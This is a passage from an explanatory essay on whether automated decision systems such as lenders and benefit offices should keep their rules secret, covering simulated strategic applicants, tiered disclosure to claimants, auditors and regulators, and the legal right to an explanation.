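People with few or unrepresentative contacts did worst. When applicants had few examples to learn from, the lender refused roughly half of the good applicants it would have approved if they had known the rule. One simulated user would have received a loan if she had changed nothing. Because all but one of her contacts had been refused, she misjudged the rule, altered her details and did not get the loan.

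These results weaken the case for secrecy, but they do not show that openness is always better. The applicants' reactions were simulated, and a "good" applicant was one with a high grade from Prosper, not someone who had repaid a loan. In a test on artificial data from two overlapping groups, secrecy reduced errors no matter how many examples the applicants had.

The result also depends on how the lender handles gaming. In these experiments it used a rule designed for applicants who know the bar. An ordinary rule that is easy to game may make many mistakes once people know it, which makes the condition in the proof harder to meet. The benefit office uses such a rule, and secrecy might well reduce its errors for a while. Ghalme and colleagues make a stronger case against secrecy when an office has already prepared for gaming.

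### Different details for different readers

An operator does not have to choose between publishing everything and explaining nothing. The benefit office could divide the information like this:

| Reader | What the office could provide | How it could limit the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The system's purpose, the kinds of data it uses, error rates and audit findings | Leave out weights and thresholds |
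| Claimant | Her own data, the real reasons for the decision and a change that would have mattered | Explain actual decisions only |
| Auditor | The model, past decisions and permission to run tests | Secure access and a confidentiality agreement |
| Regulator or court | Anything needed to check the explanation or settle a dispute | Professional secrecy and restricted access to documents |

The claimant needs enough information to find and contest an error. She doesn't need every weight, but someone should be able to check that her letter matches the model. CK could not have checked this from the phrase "equal weighting" alone. An auditor could recalculate a sample of real decisions and compare the results with the letters. This would also make it harder for a provider to show the auditor one model and use another.

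This arrangement works only if the independent readers exist and have enough time and expertise. When the Future of Privacy Forum published its timeline in 2026, only some EU countries had given notice of their contact points for supervising the AI Act. Data protection authorities already have powers under the GDPR, but a claimant may wait a long time for an answer. CK's data protection complaint led to a court decision in October 2019, but the Court of Justice did not rule until February 2025.

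Audit findings can also help attackers if the auditor publishes them too early. Security researchers often avoid this by reporting a flaw privately to the developer, allowing time for a repair and then publishing it. An auditor who found that a particular employer code cleared every claim could do the same.

### Explaining a decision without answering every question

The right to an explanation concerns a decision about a real person, so it does not entitle anyone to test thousands of invented applicants. The office could therefore check the claimant's identity, explain the decision and repeat the same explanation if she asks again, without offering an online calculator that shows the result for any set of figures.

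This would protect a neural network much more than it would protect a rule with three weights. It would also disadvantage honest people, who might want to know in advance whether a new job would affect their claim. The office could have an adviser answer such questions, slowly enough to make large-scale copying impractical.

For a simple rule, it is more useful to consider what people could do with the explanation. The office might tell a claimant that a discrepancy of 120 euros would have cleared her. A cheat can do little with that information if the office takes income from tax records, but if it relies on claimants' own declarations, he can use it to decide what to declare. The office can safely disclose more about factors that are hard to fake, particularly when it also discloses where the data came from so that an honest claimant can correct a mistake.

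Some of the changes people make in response to a rule are real improvements rather than cheating. Someone who pays off a debt after learning that it lowered her credit score has become a better borrower, but opening extra cards may only make her look like one. Ghalme and colleagues cite work by Kleinberg and Raghavan on rules that encourage real improvements. A lender could explain factors such as unpaid debts in detail, because it would benefit if people acted on the explanation.

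The hardest factors to explain are those that are easy to fake but still useful for finding fraud. The office could verify them independently, give them less weight or use them only to decide which documents to request. If it keeps such a factor secret from claimants, it should have a regulator review that choice and set a date for reconsidering it, because people may eventually work out the factor from the office's decisions.
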